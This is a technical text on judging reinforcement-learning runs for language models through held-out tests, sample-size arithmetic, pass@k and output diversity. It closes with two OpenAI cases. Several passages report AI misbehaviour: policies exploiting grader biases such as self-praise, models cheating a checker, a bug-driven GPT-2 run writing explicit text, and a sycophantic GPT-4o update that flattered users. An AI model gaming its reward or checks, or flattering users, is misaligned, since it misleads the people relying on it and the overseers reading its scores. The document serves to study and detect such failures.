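In Verma's run, held-out accuracy averaged about 26.8% at step 500 and 19.9% at step 1,000. He describes the reward as level in one chapter and rising in another, and his timeline gives a reward value only for step 1,000 (about 0.50). Either way, the reward curve would not have alerted anyone. The run collapsed visibly at step 1,302, when responses ran into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, the run collapsed again at step 1,416, and he concluded that the reward was at fault. The held-out score had shown the problem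 about 300 steps before the first collapse.

His remedy multiplies the four extra terms by F1 · σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. This factor is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so a wrong answer gains nothing from being well grounded. It also cancels the penalties on wrong answers, so ten repeated searches that end in a wrong answer are not penalized. Anyone who uses a factor like this should log each term before the multiplication.

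### Reading the components separately

By step 1,000, grounding had reached about 88% and the agent made about one query per question. If the 88% is the share of answers that a retrieved passage supports, and it applies to the same questions, at least 68% of all answers were grounded but not an exact match. The query count doesn't fit Verma's claim that the agent had learned to search a lot. One search was probably the easiest way to get text to repeat, and a single query can't be redundant. Three of the five components therefore looked better than before, which is why their sum was uninformative.

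In a comparison run that dropped the extra terms and used F1 as the only reward, the agent flooded the search tool with queries and collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. This failure is visible in the logged number of searches per question.

Verma's timeline has no column for F1, the component closest to the goal. F1 and exact match can also diverge for a harmless reason. If the reference answer is one word and the agent replies with a five-word sentence that contains it, F1 is 0.33 and exact match is 0. Wordier answers may therefore explain part of a drop in exact match, and plotting both metrics on the same held-out questions would show how much.

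To see such differences, Verma logged one line per episode with the queries, the retrieved documents, each reward component and the type of failure. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the agent often found the right evidence but gave an imprecise answer. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, the search usually missed the relevant page. An average score would have shown only that both were low. Because verl passed his reward function only the response text and the reference answer, the function had to extract the queries and passages from the text. A mistake in that extraction could corrupt both the log and the reward, which is a reason to save the full responses too.

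### A higher reward and a worse counselor

The same divergence appears in a run with a learned reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a preprint from the health company Sword Health, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In one, the model replied to patients as a counselor, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgments. In the other, the model wrote short stories. They tested checkpoints on outside benchmarks, MindEval for counseling and EQ-Bench for stories.

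They also ran a version with penalties. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 responses and wrote a penalty for any undesirable habit that the reward model seemed to favor.

| Run | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
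| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Choosing between the runs by reward-model score would have selected the worse model on both tasks. Breaking the benchmark into its parts is as useful as breaking up the reward. MindEval averages five ratings, and about half of the fall in the counseling score came from one of them, the quality of communication specific to AI systems. That rating fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. By the end, about 60% of the replies began with "Okay".

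A held-out score can be informative even if it doesn't fall. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked a true reward for models that could cheat their checker. When the cheating began, the true reward leveled off in two models and dropped in two others. So a training reward that climbs while the held-out score stays flat is already a reason to read responses, although a short plateau can also be the ordinary lag between learning and metrics.

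### What makes a test independent of the reward

A held-out evaluation needs new prompts, because a policy can learn answers or habits that work only on its training questions. It also needs a different scorer, because the policy's exploits will probably still earn high scores on new prompts if the same reward model grades them. Stiennon and colleagues used human labelers as the different scorer in OpenAI's summarization experiments, and Gao and colleagues later used a separate gold reward model.

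A different scorer can still share the reward's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied training in which a language model scores responses against written criteria. Policies learned to exploit biases in the scoring, such as higher scores for self-praise. Their scores fell on benchmarks for the trained task, but some policies barely declined on Arena-Hard, a general test in which another language model compares pairs of responses. The paper's hypothesis is that this judge favored the same habits. When the reward comes from a language model, a test scored by exact answers, running code or people is safer.

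Tests outside the trained task detect damage to a model's other abilities. Kutalev and Markoff stopped PPO when any benchmark score began to fall, using tests of grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), exam questions (MMLU), common-sense reasoning (Winogrande) and several others. The final model lost little or nothing on these tests, but in side-by-side comparisons with the starting model it was worse on some of the ten types of task they had trained it for. Stopping when a score fell protected the model's general abilities, but the scores could not show whether its ordinary responses had improved.

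A rule that stops the run when any score falls must also allow for noise. If each of five unchanged scores has a 5% chance of appearing to fall, and the errors are independent, at least one will appear to fall in 23% of checks. Over ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

A test on the trained task can also fail to show how the agent answers. Verma points out that an agent that searches and uses what it finds can have the same exact-match score as one that answers from memory. Only the first is likely to answer correctly when it hasn't memorized the facts. Reporting accuracy separately for answers given with and without a search would distinguish the two agents.

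### Thirty-six questions against five hundred

Verma at first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per benchmark. At step 750, his best agent scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. When he tested it on 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

The expected error follows from treating each question as an independent draw that the model gets right with probability $p$. The share of $n$ questions answered correctly then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value:

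$$\text{half-width} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this gives ±16.3 points for 36 questions, ±9.8 for 100, ±4.4 for 500 and ±3.1 for 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

The first TriviaQA score was 24 out of 36 (66.7%), with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the later 55.6% doesn't contradict it. But the TriviaQA and Natural Questions scores both fell on the larger test, as one would expect when a checkpoint is chosen for its high scores. On the small test, Verma's agent appeared to match a published search agent almost twice its size on Natural Questions. His book gives the published agent's score as 41.2% in one place and 48.0% in another. Verma's agent scored 35.0% ± 4.2 on the larger test, which is below both figures.

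Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing checkpoints and says that a test of that size can detect a difference of 5 points. That is slightly too optimistic if each checkpoint answers its own 500 questions. The errors of both scores then enter the difference, and its half-width is $\sqrt{2} \times 4.4$, or ±6.2 points. Giving both checkpoints the same questions is better, because only the questions on which they disagree contribute to the error. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions and the gap is 5 points, the half-width is

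$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 - 0.05^2}{500}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}.$$

The same arithmetic applies to the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%, but Verma gives no test size beside these figures. If the average covered the six benchmarks in his results table at 36 questions each, or 216 questions in total, the fall is about 1.7 standard errors. With 500 questions per benchmark, it would be more than six standard errors. The collapse that followed makes a real decline likely, but the two numbers alone may not be enough to prove it.

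In a healthy run, by contrast, Verma trained another 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and tested it on a large set of 1,319 questions. Its score rose from 81.7% to 93.0% in 50 steps and reached 94.6% at step 100. From then until step 250, the score changed by at most four questions between checkpoints. He concludes that he should have stopped training earlier.

Adding questions does not make scores comparable if the test changes. Verma reports two evaluations of the same checkpoint, each with 500 questions per benchmark, that averaged 30.8% and about 23.1%. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the 7.7-point gap. He lists possible causes, including differences in the questions, tool description, answer extraction or retriever state, but does not settle the absolute score. The checkpoint ranked first in both evaluations, so the comparison between versions is more trustworthy than either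 average.

### How many training runs a gain requires

A larger test gives a better estimate of one checkpoint's accuracy. It can't show whether a new training method is better, because two runs of the same method with different random seeds also end at different scores. If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$ and each method has $n$ runs, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$, with a 5% risk of a false positive, $\Delta$ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

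$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Verma measured a standard deviation of about 0.05, or 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, compared with 44 for a gain of 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. Few teams can do that many runs, so most small gains from single runs are weak evidence.

Reducing the variation between runs can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, a 4-bit version of the model had about a third of the standard deviation of the ordinary one, which cut the required number of runs from 56 to about 7. The formula needs the variation between independent runs, and using the variation between checkpoints of a single run would give the wrong number.

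A team can still act on a single run. To decide whether a checkpoint is worse than the previous one, it needs enough evaluation questions. The number of seeds matters when the team wants to attribute a result to the training method.

### Decoding and answer extraction

Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 2024 AIME with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Its score rose from 10.0% before training to 26.7% after. When he repeated the comparison with thinking mode on, so that both models wrote out long reasoning before answering, the untrained model scored 45.8% and the trained one 22.2%.

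The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain under greedy decoding was five problems, which is less than two standard errors. The drop in score is an average over several seeds, and Verma reports that it held up in a later statistical check. He attributes most of the apparent gain to how the test extracted a single answer from each response. Evaluations should use the same decoding mode that people will use, and if the mode changes partway through a run, the earlier scores can't be compared with the later ones.

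Answer extraction can produce misleading scores even when the decoding mode stays the same. One of Verma's early tests allowed 512 tokens with thinking mode on. Many responses hit the limit before reaching an answer, so the script searched the unfinished text for anything that looked like one. Verma concluded that the model was broken. When he turned thinking off, allowed 2,048 tokens and accepted only answers in the required box, the trained model scored 90.5% and the base model 89.5%. The one-point difference was about a third of a standard error, so the corrected test showed that the model still worked but had not measurably improved.

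Other test settings also affect an agent's score. When Verma allowed four turns per question, accuracy on questions that need several searches rose by about 15 points. Rewording the search tool's description added about 1 point on average without any training. The base model and every checkpoint should run through the same script so that such changes don't affect the comparison. Logging the share of test responses that hit the length limit or contain no readable answer would also have revealed the 512-token mistake immediately.

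### Contaminated tests and checkpoints chosen on the test set

A test is contaminated if the model has already trained on its questions or close copies of them. Suppose 50 of 500 test questions leaked into the training data, and reinforcement learning raises the model's success on those from 50% to 100% by making it recall the answers more reliably. The overall score rises by 5 points, although the model has gained no new ability. Comparing with the base model's score from the same script does not remove this error, because recall improved during reinforcement learning.

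Contamination is easiest to find in the training prompts. Teams that train on past competition problems and test on the same competition, as the ByteDance researchers did with the AIME, have to keep the test year out of the training set. Searching for long word sequences shared by the two sets will find copies but miss translations and rewordings. Outsiders usually can't inspect data from earlier stages of training, so the best check there is a test written after that data was collected. With search agents, a live web search can also contaminate the test by returning pages that contain its answers. Verma's agent searched a fixed index of Wikipedia, which avoids most of this risk but put the agent at a disadvantage on PopQA against agents that used Google.

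Choosing a checkpoint by its test score contaminates the test in a milder way. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors. The best will score about 63% on average on 36 questions, and about 53% on 500. The inflation is smaller, but still present, when all ten answer the same questions, because their errors overlap.

Baldo and colleagues report the counseling score at the best checkpoint, chosen by its score on the benchmark itself, and at step 200. The penalties add 0.23 points at the best checkpoint and 0.43 at step 200. The step-200 comparison avoids selection on the benchmark, but it depends on where the run happened to end.

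Kutalev and Markoff's stopping rule has the same side effect. They stopped training when a benchmark fell, which partly explains why they found that the benchmarks hardly fell. Their side-by-side comparison, which they didn't use to decide when to stop the PPO run, gave a less flattering result. A team can likewise keep its final evaluation independent of the choice of checkpoint by splitting its held-out questions in two, using one half to choose a checkpoint and running the other half only once, on that checkpoint.

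## Pass@k and output diversity before and after reinforcement learning

Held-out accuracy is usually measured with one answer per question, so it can rise while the model stops solving problems it used to solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this loss by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models solved more problems when given enough attempts.

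### What pass@k measures

If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The pass@k score on a test is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy with sampled answers. Verma treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage.

Suppose a base model solves every problem with probability 0.3. After training, it solves half of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest. The last row shows a different training outcome with the same pass@1.

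| Success probability | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: 0.3 on every problem | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.997 |
| Trained: 0.9 on half, 0 on the rest | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained: 0.45 on every problem | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |

Pass@1 averages the success probabilities, so large gains on some problems can outweigh a total loss on others. The first column alone makes the two trained models look equally good. The loss is also hard to reverse with more of the same training. All the answers that GRPO samples for a lost problem fail and get the same reward, so the model can relearn the problem only through what it learns from other problems.

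The simplest way to measure pass@k is to sample $k$ responses per problem and check whether any is correct, but this gives only a 0 or a 1 for each problem. A less noisy method samples $n \geq k$ responses, counts the $c$ correct ones and calculates

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all sets of $k$ responses, drawn from the $n$, that contain no correct one. The estimate is unbiased, and a single batch of $n$ responses is enough to estimate pass@k for every $k$ up to $n$. Putting $c/n$ into the first formula instead would underestimate pass@k on average. With one correct response out of 16, for example, half of all sets of eight contain it, so the unbiased estimate of pass@8 is 0.5, while the first formula gives 0.40.

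At $k = n$ the estimate for each problem is again either 0 or 1. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each of their curves, so at the right-hand end of the curve a problem with one correct response in 1,024 counts as fully solved.

### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B base models and Llama 3.1 8B with versions other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. The tests ranged from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 AIME, with $k$ up to 128 on most of them and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC competitions. They ran similar comparisons for programming and for questions about images, in both cases starting from instruction-tuned models.

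The trained models had higher pass@k at small $k$, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$. Two trained models known for strong AIME results started with a lead of nearly 30 points but eventually fell behind. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

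Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ones. They also found that the trained model's responses were plausible under the base model, as measured by low perplexity, but they checked only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every $k$.

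Lower token entropy explains part of the loss. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. This fits the earlier evidence that the usual reverse KL does little to preserve diversity.

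They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO step | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

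On the test problems, pass@1 rose 15 points over the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point, or about seven problems. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Most of the loss in pass@256 came after most of the gain in pass@1, so an engineer tracking both would have had good reason to consider stopping early.

The same data weaken the claim that base models always outscore RL-trained models at large $k$. In a comparison of six algorithms, PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ all scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the test problems. The GRPO figures match those for step 150, so the comparison probably comes from early in training, before the losses in pass@k had built up.

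### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1024 of 64%. A base model that often guesses could therefore catch up with the RL-trained model at high $k$ without reasoning well.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each response's reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a version trained by DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k,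 as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $k$ up to 1,024.

The advantage was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve the MATH-500 and AMC problems in a few tries, perhaps because it had seen them before, and that Minerva's physics questions were too far from the training data. The judge may also have affected the results because it marks incomplete reasoning as wrong, so a base model that skips steps could lose credit for a sound but brief solution.

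They also explain why rewarding only the answer could improve the reasoning. If correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and 30% of responses reason correctly, the average reward is 0.34. GRPO then gives correctly reasoned responses an average advantage of about +1.2 and flawed ones about −0.5. The argument fails for problems where a flawed shortcut reaches the right answer more often than correct reasoning does.

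To check whether the models were reaching correct answers by guessing, Yue and colleagues read every correct response to the hardest problems each model could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but the base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where passing a set of tests by luck is very hard. Guessing probably explains much of the AIME result at very high $k$, but it doesn't explain the programming result.

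A team can also use the stricter measure during training. When Wen and colleagues reran DAPO, after 180 steps the model answered most easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

### Whether longer training brings gains at high k

Another reply is that the runs Yue and colleagues studied were too short. According to Wen and colleagues, the 2025 paper *ProRL* suggested that earlier experiments had trained on a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, cite *ProRL* as evidence that longer training produces new kinds of solutions. Wen and colleagues agree that it found new reasoning patterns but add that it also reported a loss in pass@k. They also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reported statistically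 significant gains in pass@k up to $k = 1{,}024$.

Yao and colleagues argue that each side is right about a different stage of training. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways. Method A has a probability of 0.50 and succeeds 60% of the time, method B has a probability of 0.49 and always fails, and method C has a probability of 0.01 and always succeeds. The average reward is 0.31. Since logits move in proportion to probability times advantage, A's logit rises about 21 times as fast as C's, and variety shrinks during this stage.

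Once B has disappeared and A's probability has reached 0.99, the average reward is 0.604. A is now slightly worse than average and C is much better, so updates move probability from A to C, but only when the model samples C. With eight responses per prompt, C appears in about one group in 13. If the early updates had pushed its probability down to 0.001, it would appear in one in 125. So longer training can recover a rare method only if the early stage hasn't made it too rare to sample.

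Pass@256 does not recover in Yue and colleagues' run or in the more recent one below, though both may have ended before the second stage began. Testing only small values of $k$ can mislead in the other direction, by missing the point where the base model overtakes the trained one. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the trained 7-, 8- and 9-billion-parameter models stayed well ahead of their base models at every $k$ tested, but the largest $k$ was 16, below the point where most of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed.

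### Gains and losses in the same run

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted which problems a model could solve before and after training instead of relying on the average. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 140 steps, about 20 passes through 7,500 problems, and sampled 256 responses to each of 976 held-out problems before and after training. The base model failed every attempt at 265 of these problems. The trained model solved 38 of those 265 at least once, but failed every attempt at 152 of the 711 problems the base model had solved.

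Some of these changes are noise, because a model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of never solving it in 256 attempts. If the success rate has not changed and the two evaluations produce one correct response in total, that response is equally likely to come from either evaluation. With two correct responses, the chance that both come from a given evaluation is 25%, and with five, the chance that all do is 3%.

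| Correct responses in the evaluation where the model solved the problem | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Resampling noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the imbalance. The result also looks worse for the trained model under the stricter count. The trained model lost about four problems for every one it gained in the first row, and more than ten in the last.

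Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that a falling pass@256 does not prove that the model learned nothing new. They point out that GRPO typically samples eight responses per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already practically 1. In their account, further updates on that problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256, and they keep concentrating the policy on its most likely solutions. They tested this by updating only on problems where all eight responses had failed, using a fixed reward of −1 so that these groups still produced a gradient. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

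The timing agrees with Yue and colleagues' run. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A method that concentrated updates on rarely solved problems matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests, but its pass@1 on MATH-500 was lower than GRPO's (75.6% against 77.5%). Each method had only one run, and all the runs used the same small model.

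In standard mathematics runs on open models, the losses at high $k$ are usually larger than the gains, but both are real. The choice of problems to update on affects the balance between them. It is still unclear whether much longer or more varied training reverses the loss.

### Diversity beyond pass@k

Researchers noticed the loss of variety in outputs before they began training models on checkable problems. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites work by Kirk and colleagues (2023) on how hard it is to get diverse responses from models trained on human preferences. A chat model with this problem gives similar replies each time. Chen and colleagues point out that in a reasoning model, the loss directly lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

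Pass@k can't detect every loss of variety. If a model solves a problem by two methods and training removes one, pass@k stays at 1 for that problem. The loss lowers pass@k only on problems that no other method solved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k doesn't capture some forms of diversity.

The easiest measure to add is the number of distinct final answers per prompt, because the checking program already extracts the answers. It is most useful on problems the model has not solved. Eight different wrong answers suggest that the model is still searching, while eight identical ones suggest that it has settled on a mistake. The measure is nearly useless on solved problems, because every correct response has the same answer. The number also falls as accuracy rises, so it needs to be plotted for failed responses alone.

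N-gram diversity measures how varied the wording is by dividing the number of distinct short word sequences in a set of responses by the total number. "Let x be the number of apples" and "Let n be the number of apples" contain 12 two-word sequences, of which 8 are distinct, so the score is 0.67 even though the reasoning is identical. Long responses tend to repeat common phrases, so the score can fall just because responses have become longer.

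Embedding similarity converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then averages the similarity between pairs of vectors. This makes it less sensitive to changes of wording. But all the responses to one problem discuss the same triangle or the same train, so their vectors can be similar even when one response uses algebra and another uses geometry.

Counting solution strategies comes closest to what a team wants to know. A person or a language model reads the responses to a problem and groups them by strategy. The result depends on how finely the reader divides the strategies. A raw count also depends on which responses happen to be sampled, since a strategy that the policy uses 2% of the time appears in a set of 16 responses only 28% of the time. The exponential of the entropy of the strategy shares is more stable. It is 2 when the policy uses two strategies equally often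 and 1.06 when the split is 99% to 1%, even though the policy still uses both. Grouping responses takes too much work to do at every step, so this measure suits a few dozen problems at a handful of checkpoints.

### Tracking pass@k during a run

Chen and colleagues' evaluation needs about 250,000 responses per checkpoint on the held-out problems. Their training sampled 8,192 responses per step, so one evaluation takes as much sampling as 30 training steps, and the whole run was only 140 steps. A smaller version with 100 problems and 64 responses each needs 6,400 responses, fewer than one training step uses. Ten such checks would add about 6% to the run's sampling.

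Pass@k is most sensitive to a given percentage change in $p$ when $p$ is about $1/k$, so pass@16 works best for problems the model solves about 6% of the time, and pass@256 for those it solves 0.4% of the time. With 64 responses per problem, pass@1 and pass@16 are reasonable choices. At $k = 64$, a single lucky response would count as a solved problem, compared with a quarter of one at $k = 16$. If the 100 problems all have success rates near 6%, sampling noise in the difference in pass@16 between two checkpoints is about ±5 points, so confirming a smaller drop takes more responses. The full evaluation is still worth running on the base model and on the checkpoint the team intends to keep, because pass@16 largely misses losses among very rarely solved problems.

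The prompts should be problems that the base model solves occasionally, perhaps 2% to 30% of the time. On easier problems, pass@k can stay high despite a large drop in success rate. For example, a problem whose success rate falls from 50% to 20% still has a pass@16 of 97%. After selecting the problems, the team should sample the base model again to get the baseline. Some problems will have been selected only because the base model got lucky on them, and without fresh samples their scores would appear to fall during training.

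Held-out problems are better than training problems for tracking pass@k. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell by 2.9 points on the training problems and 5.2 on the test problems. Questions with few possible answers should be left out, since random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives a pass@4 of 94%. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models on medical records, uses a stricter version of pass@k for such questions.

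Scoring also needs care, because base models often give the right answer in the wrong format. Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box, which raised the base model's scores on every test. A stricter rule would count some of the base model's correct solutions as failures and make the drop in scores after training look smaller than it is.

Both runs lost most of their high-$k$ performance after held-out pass@1 had nearly stopped rising, so a few checks are enough early on, with more frequent checks once pass@1 levels off. Between checks, an engineer can use the training log as a rough substitute that needs no extra sampling. A run that goes through its data 20 times samples each problem 160 times, so the engineer can count the problems that the model solved earlier but has failed in all 32 of its latest attempts. The latest eight attempts alone are too few, because a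 problem with a pass@256 of 90% still produces eight failures in a row 93% of the time. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) uses a similar count, the number of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts, to measure a model's limits.

For agents, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines PASS@(k,T), the chance of success within $k$ attempts that each allow $T$ rounds of interaction with tools. More rounds can also raise the score, so $T$ has to stay fixed when checkpoints are compared.

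Whichever version a team uses, it should save the list of lost problems along with the average. Comparing the base model's correct responses to those problems with the trained model's failures can show whether the trained model has stopped using a useful method or only formats its answers differently.

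## Reading samples in two OpenAI cases

Someone reading a model's responses may notice a fault that nobody had thought to measure. OpenAI has described two training failures in which such reading mattered. In 2019, its researchers discovered a fault only after training had ended. In 2025, the company went ahead with a release despite testers' doubts.

### A sign error that left the text fluent

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, to continue book passages in a positive, happy tone. Their method was much like the one in OpenAI's later summarization experiments, with a reward model and a KL penalty, but labelers picked the best of four continuations instead of comparing two. The researchers told the labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative,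 even if it was cheerful.

While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. A reversed reward usually leads to gibberish, but in this case the KL penalty changed sign too. The paper doesn't print the faulty code. Its description fits two reversals that cancelled each other for the KL term:

| Version | Quantity the policy maximizes |
|---|---|
| Intended | $r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
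| Whole reward reversed | $-r+\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
| KL sign reversed as well | $-r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |

In the second row, the policy receives a bonus for drifting away from normal English. In the third, it is rewarded for the text that labelers like least and still penalized for drifting. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

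The labelers may have seen the problem earlier. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a way for any labeler to stop a bad run, similar to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker halt the production line. This would help only if labelers saw the output during training, as they did in the team's online setup. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the usual delay between generating a sample and receiving its label as about 30 minutes. If the faulty run worked this way, labelers were reading explicit text while the researchers slept, and could only choose the least bad of four continuations.

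### Which curves would have shown the error

The paper has no curves for the faulty run, but the team's usual setup suggests what they would have looked like.

| Panel | Probable appearance |
|---|---|
| KL to reference | normal, near its target |
| Reward as the optimizer received it | rising |
| Reward model's original score | falling well below zero |
| Response length | constant, at 24 tokens |
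| Critic's explained variance | normal |
| Share of comparisons won against the reference policy | falling toward zero |

In the main sentiment runs, the trainer adjusted the KL coefficient to hold the KL near 10 nats. If the reference policy writes some kind of text with probability $P$, a policy can write only that kind with a KL of $-\log P$. If 1% of the reference policy's continuations were explicit, a policy could write only explicit text with a KL of 4.6 nats, less than half the target.

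The critic would have learned to predict the reversed reward as easily as the correct one. The reward model's original score would have revealed the error, because the team had scaled it to average zero on the reference policy's text. If the team had logged the score only after the sign change, the run would have looked successful.

The last row comes from the team's validation samples. At a constant rate during online training, labelers compared two continuations from the reference policy with two from the current one. An alarm on the results of these comparisons could have stopped the run within about an hour of the text turning bad.

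### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

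According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combined several reward signals in training and added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

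Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

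The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's metrics for such tests include thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on them, whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. The testers' judgment depended less on the reward.

It is unclear how specific their warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If so, the company had a specific problem to investigate before the launch.

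OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. Testers who compare each update only with the one before it can miss a fault that builds up over several updates, so they also need to compare each update with the same older version.

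### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give interactive testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch.

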